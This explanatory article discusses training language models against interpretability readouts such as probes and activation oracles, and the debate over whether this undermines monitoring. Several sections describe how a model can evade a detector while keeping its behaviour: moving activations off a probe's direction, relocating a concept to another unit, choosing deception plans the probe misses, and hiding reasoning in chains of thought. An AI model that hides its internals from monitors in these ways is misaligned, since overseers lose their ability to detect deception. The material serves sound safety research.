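# Whether training on interpretability readouts counts as supervising a model's outputs

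## What a readout is and how it can enter training

An interpretability readout is a number or text that an inspection tool computes from a neural network's internal state, rather than from the output the network gives its user. A typical example is a deception score computed while a language model writes an answer. Researchers built these tools to examine and monitor models, but some now also use the results in training, changing the model in ways that improve the score. Researchers disagree about whether this is ordinary supervision of one more output or a different kind of training that ruins the tool. Much of the disagreement depends on how the readout is computed and used in training.

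### Activations, output heads and probes

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer combines its input with weights, the numbers adjusted during training, to produce new vectors for the next layer. Running the model once from input to output is called a forward pass, and the numbers that the layers compute along the way are the model's activations. Unlike the weights, the activations change with each input, so they can carry information about what the model is processing at that moment.

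A network's final layer, the output head, turns activations into the output developers train the network to produce. In a chat model, the head computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A program draws the next token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Developers can replace one head with another. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes building a reward model, which is a network that grades text, by taking a pretrained language model and replacing the layer that scores the vocabulary with a linear layer that produces a single number at the last token.

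A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher fits to the activations of some chosen layer in order to read one property from them. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear version for networks that recognise images. For a yes-or-no property the formula is

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

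Here h is the activation vector, w is a list of probe weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so p can serve as a probability.

Suppose a toy model has three activations and a toxicity probe with w = (1.5, 0.5, −2) and b = −0.5. If a sentence produces h = (2, −1, 0.5), then w·h = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, adding b gives 1.0, and p is about 0.73, so the sentence is probably toxic. A second sentence with h = (0.5, −1, 0.5) gives a sum of −1.25 and a p of about 0.22. A third with h = (2, 1, 1) differs from the first in two of its three entries, but w·h is again 1.5 and p is again about 0.73. The probe only measures position along w, so activations can move in any direction perpendicular to w without changing the score, and a real model has thousands of independent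 directions like this.

Fitting a probe takes little data. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) had a one-billion-parameter model answer toxic comments, averaged its activations over each answer, and used a separate text classifier to label the answers as toxic or not. They then fitted w and b by logistic regression on 500 examples per probe. Other designs keep more of the sequence. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses probes with an attention mechanism, which weighs the activations at different tokens, because whether a claim is false depends on its context.

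An accurate probe shows that the information is present at that layer in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses the probe's direction to produce its behaviour. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student course project on a very small model, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) found a probe that separated correct from incorrect arithmetic almost perfectly. But when they pushed the activations along the probe's direction, accuracy changed no more than when they pushed in a random direction. Their test was small (97 partly written solutions), but this gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses is familiar in work on probes.

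A probe and a linear output head have the same mathematical form, a weighted sum of activations. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, grants that no sharp line separates a model with a probe on it from a model with an auxiliary output head. The difference is in how training shapes the activations they read. Alain and Bengio point out that training an ordinary network directly pushes the last layer to make the answer linearly readable, while any such readability in earlier layers is a by-product. They compared their probes to thermometers and took care that the measurement never influenced the model. A probe does influence the model once its score is used in training.

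Several other tools produce readouts:

- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few entries, or features, from a large learned dictionary. The strength of one feature is a number that can stand in for p.
- Activation Oracles, which Anthropic describes, are language models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language.
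- Natural language autoencoders consist of one model that describes an activation in words and another that rebuilds the activation from the description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report that the descriptions usually get the theme right but sometimes invent details.

Byrnes counts any process that turns activations into numbers as a readout, however complex. This includes an imaginary team of researchers who stop the model after each forward pass, study its state for a week and grade it for scheming from 0 to 10.

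### Losses, rewards and the KL penalty

Training adjusts a model's weights to improve a number. In supervised training, that number is the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the desired output. The usual loss for language models is high when the model gave low probability to the token that came next. Backpropagation works backwards from the loss through every operation of the forward pass to compute the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This method requires an unbroken chain of smooth operations between each weight and the loss.

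Sampling a token at random breaks the chain of derivatives, and so does a grader outside the network. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem. The model, which this literature calls the policy, writes whole responses, and a grader assigns each one a number, the reward. Training then raises the probability of responses that scored well compared with the others. The grader doesn't need to be differentiable, so it can be a program that checks arithmetic, a person or a reward model.

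Graders have faults, and training tends to produce policies that exploit them. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the reward in training on human preferences as at best a proxy for what developers want, which is why the procedure needs some restraint. The usual restraint is the KL penalty, which subtracts more from the reward as the policy drifts further from a reference model, commonly the model before reinforcement learning. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this drift as the difference between the two models' probability distributions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this penalizes the policy for making outputs likely when the reference model gave them low probability. The penalty also keeps the policy's text close to the kind of text developers trained the grader on.

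The KL penalty depends only on outputs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, in practice, developers estimate it token by token from the probabilities that the two models assign to the same text. A change in activations that doesn't alter those probabilities adds nothing to the penalty.

### Five uses of a readout

The most cautious use is inspection after training. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their descriptions to an early version that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to training data where the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not. Researchers can also use a readout to choose among finished answers without changing the weights. Yeung and Ramaswamy had their model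 write 16 solutions to each puzzle and kept the one with the highest probe score, which raised accuracy from 55 to 67 percent.

The most forceful use makes the readout a term in the loss. Wehner and Fritz trained their model on toxic comments with

total loss = language-modelling loss + λ × p,

where p is the toxicity probability that the probe computes from layer 20 and λ sets how much it counts. Their aim was to let a model learn the content of an unfiltered dataset without picking up its tone. The probe's formula is smooth, so backpropagation runs straight through it into the weights below. Each update therefore includes a component that moves the activations in the direction that lowers p.

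A readout can also serve as a score in the reward. Prasad and colleagues did this to reduce hallucinations, meaning confident false statements. One pair of probes finds factual claims in the model's text and flags the doubtful ones. The model then decides whether to maintain, retract or correct each flagged claim, and a second pair of probes grades the retraction or correction. The reward is the probe's score multiplied by a language model's ratings for legibility and staying on topic. The reinforcement learning algorithm receives only this number, not its derivative. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) use readouts to correct the reward. Where preference data happen to favour an unwanted trait, such as excessive cheerfulness, they subtract a score for that trait from the reward.

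In a fourth arrangement, the readout supplies labels for choosing between outputs. Wehner and Fritz also generated five answers to each of 10,000 prompts and marked the answer with the lowest probe score as chosen and the one with the highest as rejected. They then applied direct preference optimisation, a method that raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model. They used the probe only to select these pairs of texts before training. Data filtering also fits this arrangement, since it uses a score to decide which examples to train the model on.

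The fifth use, editing activations during training, needs no score. A developer takes the direction that a tool has found for a concept and adds it to the activations, or removes it from them, while the model trains. Adding an unwanted concept can keep the model from learning it. Bhalla and colleagues explain that if the edit already makes the model produce the trait that the data reward, there is no pressure during training to build the trait into the weights, so the trait should be largely absent once the developer takes the edit away. Pushing against a desired trait makes the model learn it more strongly.

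### Frozen or refreshed, live model or frozen copy

Each item on this list can use either a frozen or a refreshed readout. A frozen readout is fitted before training and never refitted. A refreshed readout is refitted to the model's current activations as training proceeds; *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, an essay by an interpretability researcher, gives the example of a new probe every 100 steps. The reason to refresh is representation drift, a change during training in how the model encodes a concept. If the toy model above came to mark toxicity in its second activation instead of its first, the old w would still weight the first more heavily than the second and would miss most of the signal. Refreshing corrects for this drift, but it also exposes each new encoding to training pressure as soon as the probe has found it. The essay offers a guess, which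 commenters contested, that this will eventually produce models that are hard to probe at all.

The other choice is whose activations the tool reads. It can read those of the live model, the one being trained, either while that model writes or in a second pass over the finished text. Or it can read those of a frozen copy of the original model as the copy processes text the trained model wrote. Prasad and colleagues compute their reward this way, so the trained model can affect its score only through the words it writes. The trained model's activations also don't affect Wehner and Fritz's preference pairs, because the untrained base model both wrote and scored the candidates. A frozen copy doesn't drift during training, though the text it reads may become unlike the text on which the researchers fitted the probe.

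Anyone who trains on a readout needs another way to check the result, such as a held-out monitor, which is a detector that the developer keeps out of training. Wehner and Fritz hold out probes fitted on separate data and also fit new probes to the finished model. If the held-out probes fail and the new ones succeed, the model still encodes toxicity in a linearly readable way, but somewhere else.

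Suppose a developer trains a model against a toxicity probe and the probe's average score falls from 0.7 to 0.1. The model may have stopped writing toxic answers. It may also still write them but encode their toxicity in a direction the probe does not cover, or it may have adopted a style that the probe misjudges. The developer cannot tell from the score alone which of these happened. Describing the training as merely supervising one more output therefore implies a claim about what the training constrained and what it left free to change. That claim also determines which detectors, if any, the developer can still trust as a test.

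## Arguments for and against treating a readout as an output

People who treat a readout as one more output argue mainly from how a network computes it. If a developer stores the weights of Wehner and Fritz's toxicity probe in the same file as the model's, the model becomes a network with two heads. One head turns the last layer's activations into probabilities for the next token, and the other turns layer 20's activations into p. Developers often train networks with several heads by weighting the losses and adding them up, and Wehner and Fritz's λ is one such weight. The total loss has the same value and the same gradients whether the developer calls the extra head a probe or an output. Byrnes grants this equivalence and regards the two descriptions as two ways of thinking about the same thing.

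A commenter on Neel Nanda's 2026 essay *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* observed that a reward model with a linear head is basically a probe on the final layer. Developers have trained language models with such reward models before, and the commenter concluded that this had done nothing very bad to interpretability and that companies could manage probe-based rewards. The commenter didn't expect a probe on a middle layer to be fundamentally different.

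Training against a reward model and training against a probe can use the same formula, but the scorer is connected to the policy differently. A reward model is usually a separate network with its own activations, so training the policy can raise the score only by changing the text, as with Prasad and colleagues' frozen copy. When a probe on the live model is a term in the loss, the gradient changes the activations that the probe reads. Experience with reward models is therefore evidence about scoring with a separate network, but weak evidence about the other arrangements. Even with a separate network, policies learn to exploit the grader's faults.

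Nanda argues that training on internals should be held to the same standard of evidence as other training methods. All training pushes a model towards some measurable proxy for good behaviour, and developers accept this when the proxy is a judgement of the model's text. Forbidding the same thing for internals, without evidence that internals are worse, would apply a stricter standard to one method than to the others. He sees no fundamental reason to treat the two differently and thinks the answer depends on facts that researchers don't yet have.

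He adds that some goals may be easier to specify inside a model than in its text. Suppose two models both answer honestly, one routinely and the other only because it recognised that it was in training. A grader that sees only the text must score them equally, but a readout that detected this recognition could distinguish them.

Before the current dispute, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), by Chris Olah and co-authors, proposed that people give feedback on a model's decision-making process as well as on its decisions. Feedback on decisions can miss a fault that rarely shows up in the situations where people give feedback, but feedback on the process might catch it. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which quotes the passage, compares feedback on the process to asking students to show their work.

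### The "most forbidden technique"

In the same passage, Olah and his co-authors warned that a model may fool developers if they optimise it to look right in their interface.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, made this point more generally in *AGI Ruin* (2022). *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) quotes him: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." If training penalizes a model whenever a detector flags a bad thought, the penalty falls equally whether the model has fewer bad thoughts or has the same ones in a form the detector misses, so training pushes towards both.

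Yudkowsky's argument doesn't establish how much of the training pressure leads to honest improvement and how much to evasion. Nanda expects gradient descent to take the path of least resistance. If a model can do well at its task only by evading the detector, the detector has to withstand very strong pressure. If an acceptable solution also does well, the detector only has to be harder to evade than that solution is to adopt, which Nanda calls a much lower bar. On this view, the danger depends on the task as much as on the detector, so knowing that the score came from inside the network isn't enough to determine it.

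In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) argues that developers may train on a model's output X, but never on the method M that produced it or the tool T that analyses M, because they use T to find out that the model is misbehaving. If they train on T, he argues, they teach the model to defeat it and can no longer see the model's reasoning where they most need to.

In early 2026 critics applied the phrase to Goodfire, the interpretability company behind Prasad and colleagues' probe rewards, after it published an essay on using interpretability to shape training. According to *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, the critics were worried that if a developer detects and penalises bad thoughts, the model will learn to have the same thoughts where the detector can't find them. Goodfire seemed instead to be proposing to split the gradient into components with recognisable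 meanings and choose which ones to apply. The writer does not know whether this avoids the problem. Nanda, whose essay was partly a reply to the criticism, found it odd to single out one company for a research topic that he, Anthropic's research fellows and the safety organisation FAR had all worked on.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reports a comment in which Bronson Schoen, an AI safety researcher, answered that there is a good reason to hold text and internals to different standards. A developer who trains on behaviour can still look for hidden problems in the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, and then in the activations. After training on activations, the developer has nowhere further back to look. If bad behaviour then disappears from the readout, the obvious possibility is that the internals still carry it in a form that the tool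 can't read.

Schoen also worried about the burden of proof, arguing that companies assume a useful method is harmless until someone shows otherwise. They would probably adopt a technique that appeared to stop reward hacking, where a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in its task or grader, even if no trustworthy detector remained to confirm that it had worked.

Nanda replied that "internals" covers many tools. Training might break linear probes but not non-linear ones, all probes but not an Activation Oracle, or a probe for one concept but not probes for others. He accepted that all of these tools might turn out to be fragile, but he didn't want researchers to give up a promising method because of untested assumptions. He also doubted that there was much to lose, because he trusted no existing lie detector and regarded the use of interpretability in Anthropic's reports on new models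 as experimental. He thought that critics, to make their case, would have to show that the training either fails at its purpose or breaks an important tool.

If Nanda is right about the variety of tools, Schoen's picture of a last place to look is too simple. But Nanda's reply needs evidence that tools reading the same activations fail independently. Two probes fitted to the same layer with similar data could easily miss the same things. Nanda also thinks outside researchers could easily demonstrate obfuscation if it happens. They can do so on open models, but they usually can't access the internals of a model that a company is about to release.

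Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, proposed a narrower rule in a comment on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* He sees no strong principled reason to train on behaviour but not on the chain of thought, because good behaviour in training is itself only a proxy for good behaviour in high-stakes use. But he wants developers to exclude from training at least one measure of what the model is really thinking, and preferably several, along with anything remotely similar. He considers the chain of thought the best candidate for such a measure.

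Kokotajlo's rule separates what developers train on from what they keep for testing, rather than separating outputs from internals. A developer could follow it and still train on a probe, as long as another good test remained. The developer might also have to stop grading some kinds of text during training in order to use them as the test. What the rule forbids depends largely on what counts as "remotely similar", and judging that requires knowing which measures tend to fail together.

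### Three questions that the dispute runs together

The two sides often answer different questions. Some arguments are about whether the model computes the readout the way it computes an output. Others are about whether a good score is what the developer wants or only evidence about the rest of the network, and whether the score remains independent evidence after the developer has trained on it.

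The equivalence argument shows that a model computes a probe's score in the same way as an output. It can't settle anything else, because neither the developer's purpose nor the history of training appears in the formula for p. Byrnes, for example, grants that a probe and an auxiliary head are the same thing, but he also agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz that straightforward training of language models on readouts is almost certainly a very bad idea. His only exception is for a tool thorough enough to detect every problematic thought, which he calls a long shot.

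One argument against treating a readout as an output is that developers want a good output for itself, but use a readout as evidence of something else. A translation network gives its user a sentence. If training improves that sentence, the developer has what they wanted, regardless of how the network's internal layers changed. Users of Wehner and Fritz's model don't receive the readout p. Wehner and Fritz wanted a low p because it usually accompanies a civil answer, but training can lower p without making the answer more civil.

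The toy probe from the previous section shows how training can lower a probe's score without making the model's answers less toxic. With w = (1.5, 0.5, −2) and b = −0.5, the probe gave a toxic sentence with activations (2, −1, 0.5) a p of about 0.73. Suppose that training makes the model subtract 0.46 × w from every activation vector. The sentence's activations become roughly (1.31, −1.23, 1.42), the sum inside the sigmoid falls from 1.0 to about −2.0, and p falls to about 0.12. If the next layer then adds 0.46 × w back before it does anything else, the model writes the same toxic answer as before. The probe head's part of the loss has improved, but that is useful only if the developer wanted small numbers from that head. If the aim was to reduce toxicity, the training has achieved nothing, and the probe now gives false reassurance.

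A model's text can also be mere evidence, since developers grade answers in a limited set of situations hoping to learn, and to shape, what the model will do in others. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objects to training on human feedback for this reason. He thinks it rewards bad behaviour that looks good and makes the remaining problems harder to detect. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* similarly argues that human feedback removes obvious misbehaviour and leaves insidious misbehaviour in place, and that developers should at least not follow it with more reinforcement learning for capabilities. If these critics are right, calling a readout an output does little to show that training on it is safe, because supervising outputs has the same weakness.

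In other cases, developers use an internal score to train for something they can easily check without it. Nanda's examples are training a model to write code without excessive error handling and to adapt better to a user's language and culture. A reviewer can read the code to see whether the training worked, so nobody needs the readout as a test. Nanda guesses that such uses would harm later audits much less than attempts to train in safety. He considers reward hacking a harder case because removing it improves both safety and capability, but training a model against a readout of it might damage the ability to detect deception in general.

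**Independence after use.** To find out how well a classifier works, a developer tests it on examples kept out of training, because a good score on the training examples may only show that the classifier fitted them. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) applies this reasoning to detectors with a worked example. A developer has a list of training methods, 90 percent of which produce misaligned models, meaning models that pursue something other than what the developer intended. The developer also has a test that 90 percent of aligned models pass and 90 percent of misaligned models fail.

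Among 1,000 models from this list, 90 of the 100 aligned models and 90 of the 900 misaligned models would pass. If the developer discards every model that fails and keeps the first one that passes, that model has a 50 percent chance of being aligned. Since 18 percent of models pass, this takes five or six training runs on average.

Now suppose the developer adds a penalty to the loss for failing the test. MacDermott assumes that a tiny change of weights would let any misaligned model that fails the test pass it while staying misaligned. Training will probably make that change, so the chance of alignment stays at about 10 percent. MacDermott concedes that this is a judgement about gradient descent, not a theorem. The 50 percent figure does follow mathematically, because discarding failures applies no pressure within a run.

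He illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice asks passers-by to translate a sentence and pays the first who can. Bob puts up a poster announcing the prize and the sentence, and the first person to read it looks up the translation. Both use the same test, but Bob has told people what to optimise before he applies it.

The result in this example depends on the assumed numbers. MacDermott notes that if only 1 percent of the methods work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, saving the test for the end raises the chance of alignment to at most about 2 percent. A commenter added that training methods probably succeed or fail together, in which case trying another one helps less.

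*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, accepts that training on a test makes it a worse test and argues that training may still be the better choice. Its reasoning uses Bayes' rule in the form

odds of alignment after passing = [P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)] × odds of alignment before the test.

In MacDermott's example, the ratio in brackets is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 and the odds that a model is aligned are 1 to 9 before the test, so they are even after it passes. If the developer trains on the test until every model passes, the ratio drops to 1 and passing provides no information. But training may also have changed the odds before the test. If it raised the share of aligned models from 10 percent to more than 50 percent, the developer who trained on the test is more likely to end up with an aligned model than one who didn't, and needs only one run.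 The essay suggests that runs might cost $10 billion each, so a company may not be able to discard five.

The essay's reason for optimism is that some tests are harder to fake early in training. A weak model may be unable to misrepresent its values, so steering it then might shape the values themselves, which might persist as it becomes more capable. The ratio can also fall below 1, in which case passing counts against a model. The essay's example is a penalty on confessing mistakes, which a mostly aligned model with small faults may find harder to avoid than a dishonest model that never admits anything.

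Under Bayes' rule, the developer needs to know how much training raised the share of aligned models, but a developer who has trained on the only good test cannot measure this. The reply's suggestion avoids the problem by using good tests on throwaway runs to find out which training methods work before committing to one.

The same reasoning applies when the developer has several detectors. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends training on some of them and keeping others for evaluation, and notes that how far a detector is held out is a matter of degree. A held-out detector is useful to the extent that it catches failures the training detectors miss. According to the essay, a new probe fitted after the model has been trained against a frozen one should work fairly well.

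Refreshed probes are more controversial. Nanda guessed in his essay that training on them would eventually make models hard to probe. A commenter asked why, if a refitted linear probe has found a concept after the model moved it once, the next move should put it beyond the reach of linear probes. Nanda answered that repeated refitting puts much more pressure on whether probes can read the concept in general, whereas a frozen probe puts pressure on one direction. Another commenter guessed that reinforcement learning on a probe score would defeat more probes than backpropagation would, since backpropagation would most likely break only the probe it ran through. The reply was that nobody knows how easily a probe breaks and that researchers should find out, and neither exchange included any measurements.

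A developer can also lose independent evidence by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that evaluations can become radically misleading when training unintentionally puts pressure on properties the developer meant to hold out. Following Mowshowitz's rule exactly doesn't remove the risk either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training only on outputs can still produce reasoning text that hides bad behaviour.

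### Rewarding desires without changing beliefs

Byrnes thinks there may be a way to train on a readout without putting training pressure on the activations it measures. He takes the idea from the human brain. People react when they see a friend suffer, and also when they merely believe a distant friend is suffering. He infers that the brain's innate reward system responds to particular activations in a learned model of the world, which he describes as a natural form of interpretability-in-the-loop training.

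In his simplified picture, beliefs and desires sit in different parts of the brain and learn in different ways. Beliefs change so as to predict events better. Desires are a learned linear function of beliefs, which takes in a thought or plan and returns a number, positive if the plan seems good and negative if it seems bad. In the notation used for probes, this is

h = f(x) and value = v·h,

where f is the belief system, which turns a situation or plan x into activations h, and v is a list of weights that represents desires. Prediction errors update f, while reward updates v. The readout measures h and affects the reward, so it can change what the system wants. It gives the reward no direct means of changing f, and so no gradient that would make h harder to read. The shift in the toy example above, where the model moved its activations to satisfy the probe, couldn't arise in this way.

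Language models don't have this division, which Byrnes calls a huge difference between them and brains. One commenter suggested creating it with gradient routing, a method that limits chosen training updates to chosen parameters. Rewards based on a readout would then update only the parameters responsible for desires. The commenter pointed out that nobody knows whether such parameters exist in a language model, or how to create them without making the model less capable. Developers might have to build in the division during pretraining, and training might still defeat the readout indirectly.

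Byrnes doesn't claim that the separation is safe even in people. By his account, many autistic adults find some innate social reactions, such as the response to eye contact, overwhelming, and have learned since early childhood to direct their attention in ways that avoid triggering them. They still understand when someone is angry with them, but that understanding doesn't trigger the reaction. His description of the psychology is speculative, but it illustrates how beliefs can stay accurate while the reward system stops responding to them.

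On 13 February 2026 he added a correction to his claim that the readout creates no gradient that undermines it. Suppose a deception probe contributes to the reward, and the belief system already contains two plans. Plan A is to deceive someone in a way that sets off the probe, and plan B is to deceive them without setting it off. Prediction errors won't create plan B or push the system towards it. But if the system happens to carry out plan B, it avoids the penalty, and the reward makes it more likely to choose that plan again. A plan that only partly avoids setting off the probe might also get some reward, so the system could reach plan B in small steps.

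In the notation above, v only has to learn to value plan B more than plan A, and f can stay unchanged. The probe then reads each plan as it did before training. But it never detected plan B, and the system now chooses plan B more often, so a negative probe result is weaker evidence of honesty than before. Byrnes still considers the arrangement much less obviously doomed than training a language model directly on a readout, because the reward can't directly create plan B if the belief system doesn't already contain it. He also thinks the approach might not work at all.

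## How a readout constraint narrows the models that can be learned

In learning theory, a training procedure's model class is the set of models it can return. Requiring a readout to take certain values removes some models from that class, possibly the ones the developer was worried about. But for each removed model, the class may still contain another that gives the same answers and stores its information where the readout doesn't measure it.

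### What a constraint does to accuracy

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, asked whether interpretable models have to be less accurate. Since researchers don't agree on what interpretability is, the paper models the act of requiring it. H is the set of all classifiers a learner could choose, and H_I is the subset some judge accepts as interpretable. The judge can apply any rule, such as a limit on the depth of a decision tree. The learner then picks the classifier with the fewest errors on the training sample from H_I instead of H.

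They split the error of the chosen classifier into two parts:

error = lowest error of any classifier in the set + excess from learning on a finite sample.

Restricting the set can't lower the first part, because H already contains everything in H_I. It can lower the second part, the excess, which has an upper bound that grows with √((V + log(1/δ)) / m). Here m is the number of training examples, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and V is the set's VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that classifiers in the set can label in every possible way, so a subset can't have a higher one.

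Suppose the best classifier in H errs on 5 percent of inputs and learning from a small sample adds 10 points, while the best in H_I errs on 7 percent and learning adds 4. The constraint then reduces the total error from 15 to 11 percent. With enough data, both additions shrink towards zero, and the constraint instead raises the error by 2 points. An interpretability constraint can therefore raise or lower accuracy, depending on the task and the amount of data.

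A smaller set can also be harder to search. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of formulas with three groups of conditions, such as "(A and B) or (C and not D) or (E and F)". Finding one that fits the data is computationally intractable, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. Yet every such formula is equivalent to a long list of three-part conditions that must all hold, and a learner can find a suitable list efficiently. With ten yes-or-no inputs, the learner chooses from 8,000 such conditions. People would struggle to read the list, even when it gives the same answers as the formula. H therefore contains representations of classifiers, such as sets of weights, and not just the functions they compute, because two networks can agree on every input while only one counts as interpretable.

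A frozen probe fits this scheme. H is the set of all possible settings of a network's weights, and H_I is the subset for which the probe's average score stays below a threshold. The theory requires that the judgement not depend on the training sample, though it may use held-out data. A probe fitted on separate examples meets this condition, but a refreshed probe fitted to activations on the training examples doesn't, and Dziugaite and colleagues leave that case open. Their judgements are also yes or no, whereas under a loss with a term λ × p, a worse score can be offset by better predictions.

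### Constraints that a developer can check only on a sample

In *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023) studied what a developer learns by checking a constraint on a limited number of inputs. They define an explanation as any quantity g(h, x) computed from a model h and an input x. Their main example is the input gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each part of the input. A penalty is zero when the explanation has an allowed value, and the constraint keeps only the models whose average penalty is at most τ.

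The developer measures this penalty on k inputs and counts mistakes on n labelled examples. Among the models that pass the check, the one with the fewest mistakes satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ error of the best model with average penalty ≤ τ − ε
  + 2 × R_n(models with average penalty ≤ τ + ε)
  + 2 × √(ln(4/δ) / 2n).

R_n is Rademacher complexity, which measures how well models in a set can match random labels on n examples. A constraint helps by lowering this term, but if τ is so small that no good model remains, it hurts by raising the first term. The slack ε allows for the gap between the penalty on the sample and the penalty in general. It has one part that depends on how much the penalties vary across models and another equal to √(ln(4/δ) / 2k). With δ = 0.05 and 150 checked inputs, the second part is about 0.12. The developer needs 15,000 inputs to reduce it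 to 0.012.

Suppose a developer knows the direction of a linear model's correct weights to within an angle τ, and the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in many dimensions. The constraint then multiplies the bound on complexity by roughly sin τ. An angle of 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, reduces the bound to about a tenth, the same reduction as using 100 times as many labelled examples. For networks with one hidden layer of m units, the bound improves only if the gradient stays within 2B/3m of a reference model's gradient, where B limits the total size of the output weights. If B is fixed, wider networks therefore need tighter constraints.

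These benefits fade as labels accumulate, because the complexity terms go to zero with or without the constraint. The only effect that can remain is extra error, if the constraint excluded a better model. But developers want a deception probe because they worry about what a model will do on inputs unlike its training data, not because labels are scarce. Both theories measure error only on the distribution that the training data came from.

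The guarantee also covers only the quantity that the developer constrained. A toxicity probe's formula gives a score for any input, so the theorem can bound the average score on new inputs of the same kind. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that a low score still means a civil answer.

In one experiment, Pukdee and colleagues trained small networks to match both the outputs and the input gradients of a target network. Their method alternates between finding a nearby model that satisfies the constraint and training the main model to imitate that model's predictions. This gave a better match to the gradients on new inputs than adding a penalty to the loss, as Wehner and Fritz did with their probe. Imitating predictions can pass on a constraint on input gradients, but not necessarily one on activations.

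### The same function from different weights

An input gradient depends only on the function a network computes, so two networks that give the same output on every possible input either both satisfy a constraint on input gradients or both violate it. Their activations can still differ, so a constraint on activations can rule out one network and not the other.

Take a network with two inputs, x and c, and one layer of three linear units. Let c be +1 for a deceptive message and −1 for an honest one, and let x stand for some unrelated property that is also +1 or −1. The two are independent and each value is equally likely. The network computes

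h = (x, c, 0) and output = x + 2c,

and the readout is the second unit, which reports c exactly. Now suppose training requires the second unit to be zero. The network can move c to the third unit:

h = (x, 0, c) and output = x + 2c.

For a deceptive message with x = 1, the output is 3 both before and after the change. The outputs for the other three combinations are also unchanged. The original readout no longer detects c, but anyone who fits a new probe will find c in the third unit.

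This network has nine weights, six that build the units from the inputs and three that combine the units into the output. The constraint fixes two of these weights at zero, but the network can still compute every function it could before, namely any a·x + b·c. In the terms of Dziugaite and colleagues, the lowest achievable error is unchanged. The VC dimension is also unchanged, since it depends only on the models' outputs. The constraint therefore doesn't reduce accuracy, provide a statistical benefit, or affect behaviour.

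The result changes if the network has only two units and must output x and c separately, each as a weighted sum of the units. Without the constraint, h = (x, c) gives both outputs exactly. With the second unit held at zero, both outputs must be multiples of the first unit's value, and the lowest possible total squared error rises from 0 to 1. The constraint therefore rules out every setting of the weights that computes the original function.

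A binding constraint doesn't guarantee that the network has lost the concept. The total error is 1 whether the first unit holds x and the network forgets c, or the first unit holds c and the network forgets x. The constraint's exact wording also matters, because if the developer required only that the second unit be uncorrelated with c, the network could swap its units to h = (c, x), adjust its output weights and keep both outputs perfect.

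Whether a constraint restricts what a network can learn therefore depends on how much room the network has to store the same information elsewhere. Language models have thousands of directions in each layer, but the example doesn't show how many of them are free. Concept bottleneck models, for example, deliberately limit this room by passing every prediction through a small set of labelled units. When different settings of the weights are equivalent, the theory doesn't predict which one gradient descent will find.

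### Telling apart models that behave alike

The main reason to constrain a model's internals is that good and bad models often fit the training data equally well. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) discusses a system that learned from hospital records that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, but using it to decide who needs care would have been dangerous. A model with the correct medical rule would have fitted the records no better. Ross added a penalty on the input gradient for features that an expert had marked as irrelevant, which steers training towards models that reach their answers in other ways. He also trained series of models, each penalized for relying on the same features as the earlier ones, so that an expert could choose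 among similarly accurate models with different rules.

The models that Ross wanted to separate compute different functions that agree on the training data. Alignment researchers worry about the same situation with more capable models. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Evan Hubinger explains that rewarding good behaviour during training guarantees good behaviour only on average, and only if the model later receives the same kinds of input.

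Even then the guarantee is modest. Suppose a model misbehaves at random with a fixed but unknown probability at each step, and a developer initially considers every value of that probability equally likely. After m training steps without misbehaviour, the chance of at least one failure in n steps of use is n / (m + n + 1). For a million training steps and 100,000 steps of use, that chance is about 9 percent. Hubinger calls the developer's starting assumption conservative.

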